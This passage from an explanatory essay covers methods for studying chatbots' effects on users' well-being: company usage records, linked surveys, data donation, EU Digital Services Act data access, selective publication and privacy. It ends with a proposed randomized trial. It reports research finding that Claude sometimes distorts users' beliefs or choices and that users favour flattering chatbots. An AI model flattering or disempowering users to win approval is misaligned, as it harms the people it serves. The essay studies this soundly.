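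Alternatively, better models may have changed which conversations people rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. In 500 of them, users complain that Claude got something wrong, and 40 others, or 4% of the total, have disempowerment potential. A better model then halves the number of complaints, so users rate only 750 conversations, and the 40 with disempowerment potential make up 5.3%. The share has risen by a third although Claude is no more likely to disempower anyone. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

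### When the ratings turned negative

In the same feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true for each of the three kinds of distortion. When there were signs that Claude had actually distorted a user's value judgments or actions, ratings fell below average, but they stayed above average when there were signs that it had distorted a user's beliefs.

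The low ratings partly result from the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign of actual distortion of values and actions, and people who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The high ratings from people with distorted beliefs are more informative, because users can mark a conversation down for a harm only after they notice it. Someone who wrongly believes that the neighbours are spying on them, and thinks Claude has helped to prove it, has every reason to be grateful.

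This finding agrees with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred the flattering chatbot, which left them less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbot at random, but Sharma and colleagues could only compare conversations that differed in many ways. They could not tell how the same user would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

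Companies could make the problem worse by training models to earn good ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They had it score replies to 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. On this test, standard training doesn't seem to push Claude towards disempowering people or reliably push it away from doing so.

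### Linking records to surveys

A company can learn more by matching its records to users' survey answers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt by OpenAI. The researchers ran automated classifiers on over 3 million conversations to detect signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names or requests for support. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, which the researchers could match to each person's account.

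OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, for most kinds of emotional involvement, most power users showed signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never, while a few showed signs in more than half. It also points out that an effect on such a small group might not be visible in an average across the platform.

People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations in which they showed affection or sought support, so on this point, at least, users' reports matched their behavior. But the comparison covered only about 400 people, because it was limited to users who had answered the survey and talked to ChatGPT mostly in English. Voice mode was also available at first only on phones, while the survey appeared only on the website, so people who used only the phone app never saw it.

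The survey asked how people saw ChatGPT and whether it had changed their desire to be with others, so it still relied on users to judge ChatGPT's effect on them. Phang and colleagues also followed power users for three months and found a small group whose conversations became more emotional. They couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives had caused the change. The trial by Fang and colleagues, which OpenAI ran with MIT, was meant to fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's well-being study took the use of linked records further by surveying the same people twice.

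### How outsiders can get the data

Researchers outside the companies have four main ways to learn what is in the records.

| Route | Who chooses the question | Whose records it can cover | Data on life outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company publication | The company | All users | Only if the company runs a survey |
| Academic partnership | Both, but the company can refuse | All users, or volunteers | Whatever both agree to collect |
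| Data donation | The researchers | Users who agree to share | Whatever donors agree to answer |
| Legal duty | The researchers, within limits set by law | All users of the services covered | None, unless researchers add it |

Outside researchers who partner with a company can influence a study's design and commit the company to a plan before anyone sees the results. The MIT researchers and OpenAI, for example, registered their questions in advance and had an ethics board approve the trial. But OpenAI could have declined to take part, and without its help no other group could have repeated the trial on ChatGPT accounts set up the same way.

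In data donation, users give their conversations directly to researchers, so the researchers don't need the company to share them. ChatGPT and Claude both let users download their conversations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used data donation in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a study of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app, and 237 of them donated 4,664 chat sessions containing almost 465,000 messages.

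The donated chats suggested that people used the app for companionship more than their stated reasons implied. Only 11.8% of those surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Emotional or social support came up in about 80% of the donated sessions. Some of this was probably storytelling, since users can write romantic scenes without feeling loved, and the researchers acknowledge that companionship can be part of a role-play.

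People who used the app for companionship had lower well-being than other users, whether the researchers identified them by their stated main reason for using it (estimated coefficient −0.48), their own descriptions (−0.32) or their chats (−0.27). None of the confidence intervals included zero. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being in the two analyses that relied on the survey alone, but there was no such link in the analysis that used chat histories.

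The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* is stronger than the study supports, because Zhang and colleagues measured well-being only once. Unhappy people may have been more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and people with fewer close friends and relatives were indeed more likely to do so. The researchers found no sign that chatbot companionship made up for having fewer close relationships, but a study that followed people over time would test this better.

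About a fifth of those surveyed donated their chats, and people with the most embarrassing or alarming conversations may have been the least willing to do so. Donors did share some very private material, however, including conversations about suicidal thoughts and childhood trauma. Despite the selection problem, this approach let Zhang and colleagues link people's chats to a measure of their well-being, which they could not have done with a company's records alone.

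### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 provides for two kinds of access.

Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data that the public can't see. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show they can keep the data secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk.

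The research has to help detect or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or assess what the company is doing about them. These risks include harm to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. A study of whether a chatbot encourages delusions should qualify, but a study of whether it puts junior programmers out of work probably would not.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that researchers don't need vetting to get this data, and that those at nonprofit organisations qualify too. This access is useful for studying social media, where many posts are public, but much less so for chatbots, because nearly all conversations are private.

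The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026), it was the first AI chatbot to be designated, so Claude and Character.AI were outside these rules at that point. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers can't yet use Article 40 to get ChatGPT's records, and it isn't clear which records they will be able to request once they can.

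The Commission based its decision on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) relays *Politico*'s reporting that most conversations may fall outside the rules. The Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for. The conversations most relevant to loneliness or delusions are mostly discussions rather than searches.

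Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful. They argue that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess along with those of its service. The Commission's decision also doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, which suggests that a designation doesn't always cover everything in an app.

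Before the ChatGPT decision, the Commission had indicated that large AI models could come under the Act if a company built them into a service the EU had already designated, as Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports. This could cover Grok, the chatbot in the social network X. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI-written answers take readers away from news sites. That would harm people other than the user, and it would be hard to study without Google's records.

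Even with full access to OpenAI's usage records, researchers couldn't determine whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier, because the records don't measure loneliness. They would need to survey the users or link the records to other data.

### What companies choose to publish

Until the legal duty takes effect, the public mostly sees what companies decide to release. Some of those releases are against the companies' interests. Anthropic reported that potentially disempowering conversations with Claude were becoming more common and that users liked them. OpenAI published estimates implying that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent while using ChatGPT. A company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product, so these disclosures are more believable than favourable findings from the same source. They may still benefit a company that wants a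 reputation for candour.

Favourable findings are harder to interpret, because readers don't know what else the company found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the chatbot is harmless and a 40% chance if it is harmful. If a company runs one study and always publishes the result, a favourable result is twice as likely for a harmless chatbot as for a harmful one. If the company instead runs five independent studies and publishes one of the favourable results, if it has any, the chance that it has one to publish is 99.97% for the harmless chatbot and 92% for the harmful one. A published favourable result is then less than 1.1 times as likely for the harmless chatbot, so it is almost no evidence of harmlessness, even if the researchers did everything right.

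The best-known allegation of this kind concerns social media. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the filings, Meta worked with the research company Nielsen in 2020 to study what happened when people stopped using its apps. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then ended the project without publishing the results and dismissed them internally as tainted by negative media coverage, although some of its own researchers thought they were valid.

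Meta rejects the allegations. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations.

Meta's objection to the method has some merit, because participants' expectations could have affected their answers, as they could have in the trial in which Americans gave up AI for two weeks. But Zhao and colleagues published their results with that limitation, so other researchers could judge how serious it was, and Meta could have done the same. The plaintiffs chose the documents in the filings to win a case, and those documents don't show that any AI company has withheld similar research.

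If companies suffer for publishing bad news, some may decide not to study harm at all. A company that never looks for delusions in its chatbot's conversations has no findings to withhold or publish. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every large AI company to take the same few measurements and publish them on fixed dates. Companies could also register each study before it starts, so that outsiders would notice if the results never appeared.

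### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they haven't told their doctor or spouse. Many would object to a company analysing those conversations for research, and more would object to outsiders doing so. If people in a crisis think someone may be reading, they may stop asking for help, which could do more harm than the research prevents.

Automated analysis meets some of these objections. OpenAI's classifiers returned only categories, such as whether a conversation contained a pet name, and the researchers didn't keep the text for the study. But categories can be sensitive too. Someone flagged as showing signs of psychosis could lose a job if the record leaked, even if it included nothing they wrote. Removing names doesn't always protect people's identities, because a detailed description of an unusual life can be enough to identify someone.

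Privacy protections also limit what researchers can learn. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations one at a time, so they couldn't see whether someone became more dependent on Claude over several months. They used rated conversations to study the trend because Anthropic deletes unrated ones sooner. Keeping all conversations for longer would make gradual harms easier to find, but it would also make a leak more damaging.

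Consent is the fairest solution for studies that follow individuals, although the people who agree may again be unrepresentative. It also doesn't cover other people described in the chats, such as a former partner in a donated chat about a divorce. Researchers can remove names and have software convert the text into categories before anyone sees it, but some risk remains. Consent is less necessary for simple counts across all users, published only for large groups, because the risk to any one person is much smaller.

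### A study that would measure outcomes

A company and an independent research team could combine records, surveys and random assignment to find out whether conversations like those Sharma and colleagues flagged cause harm.

The company would invite a random sample of all account holders, including those with dormant accounts, to take part. The invitation would explain that the study concerned well-being and that participants might get a different version of the chatbot. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and opt in to any experiment of this kind. Researchers would ask participants about loneliness, relationships and recent decisions before the study began, and again after one, three, six and twelve months.

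Each participant would then be randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group would keep the ordinary chatbot. The other would get a version that, when someone asked whether their partner was a bad person, first asked what had happened and what mattered to them. Participants would use the chatbot as much as they liked, for any purpose.

The usage records and survey answers could stay separate until the analysis. The company would replace each name with a random code and send usage categories to a secure server, and the research team would send survey answers there under the same codes. This would keep participants' answers about loneliness from the company and their conversations from the research team. With participants' permission, the server could also hold payroll or hospital records.

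When people stop answering a survey, researchers usually learn nothing more about them. With usage records, researchers could check whether those people had also stopped using the chatbot or had begun using it for six hours a night. The records wouldn't show how lonely those people were, but they would show whether dropout had made the two groups different in how they used AI.

The study would need to be large. Suppose the new version changes conversations for only one participant in four, because the others never ask about anything personal, and makes that quarter 0.1 SD less lonely. Average loneliness across the whole group would fall by only 0.025 SD. With one survey at the end, the study would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A university would struggle to recruit so many, but 50,000 people are a tiny fraction of a large chatbot's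 users. Inviting only people whose records show that they discuss personal matters would reduce the number needed, but the invitation would reveal that the company had looked at those records.

This design compares two versions of a chatbot, so it wouldn't show whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one. A third group could agree to stop using the chatbot for a while, but this would raise the same difficulties as the trials that withdrew AI. To learn about effects on other people, the team could ask participants to nominate a partner or friend willing to answer a few questions. This could reach people like the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't appear in the company's ratings because they have no account.
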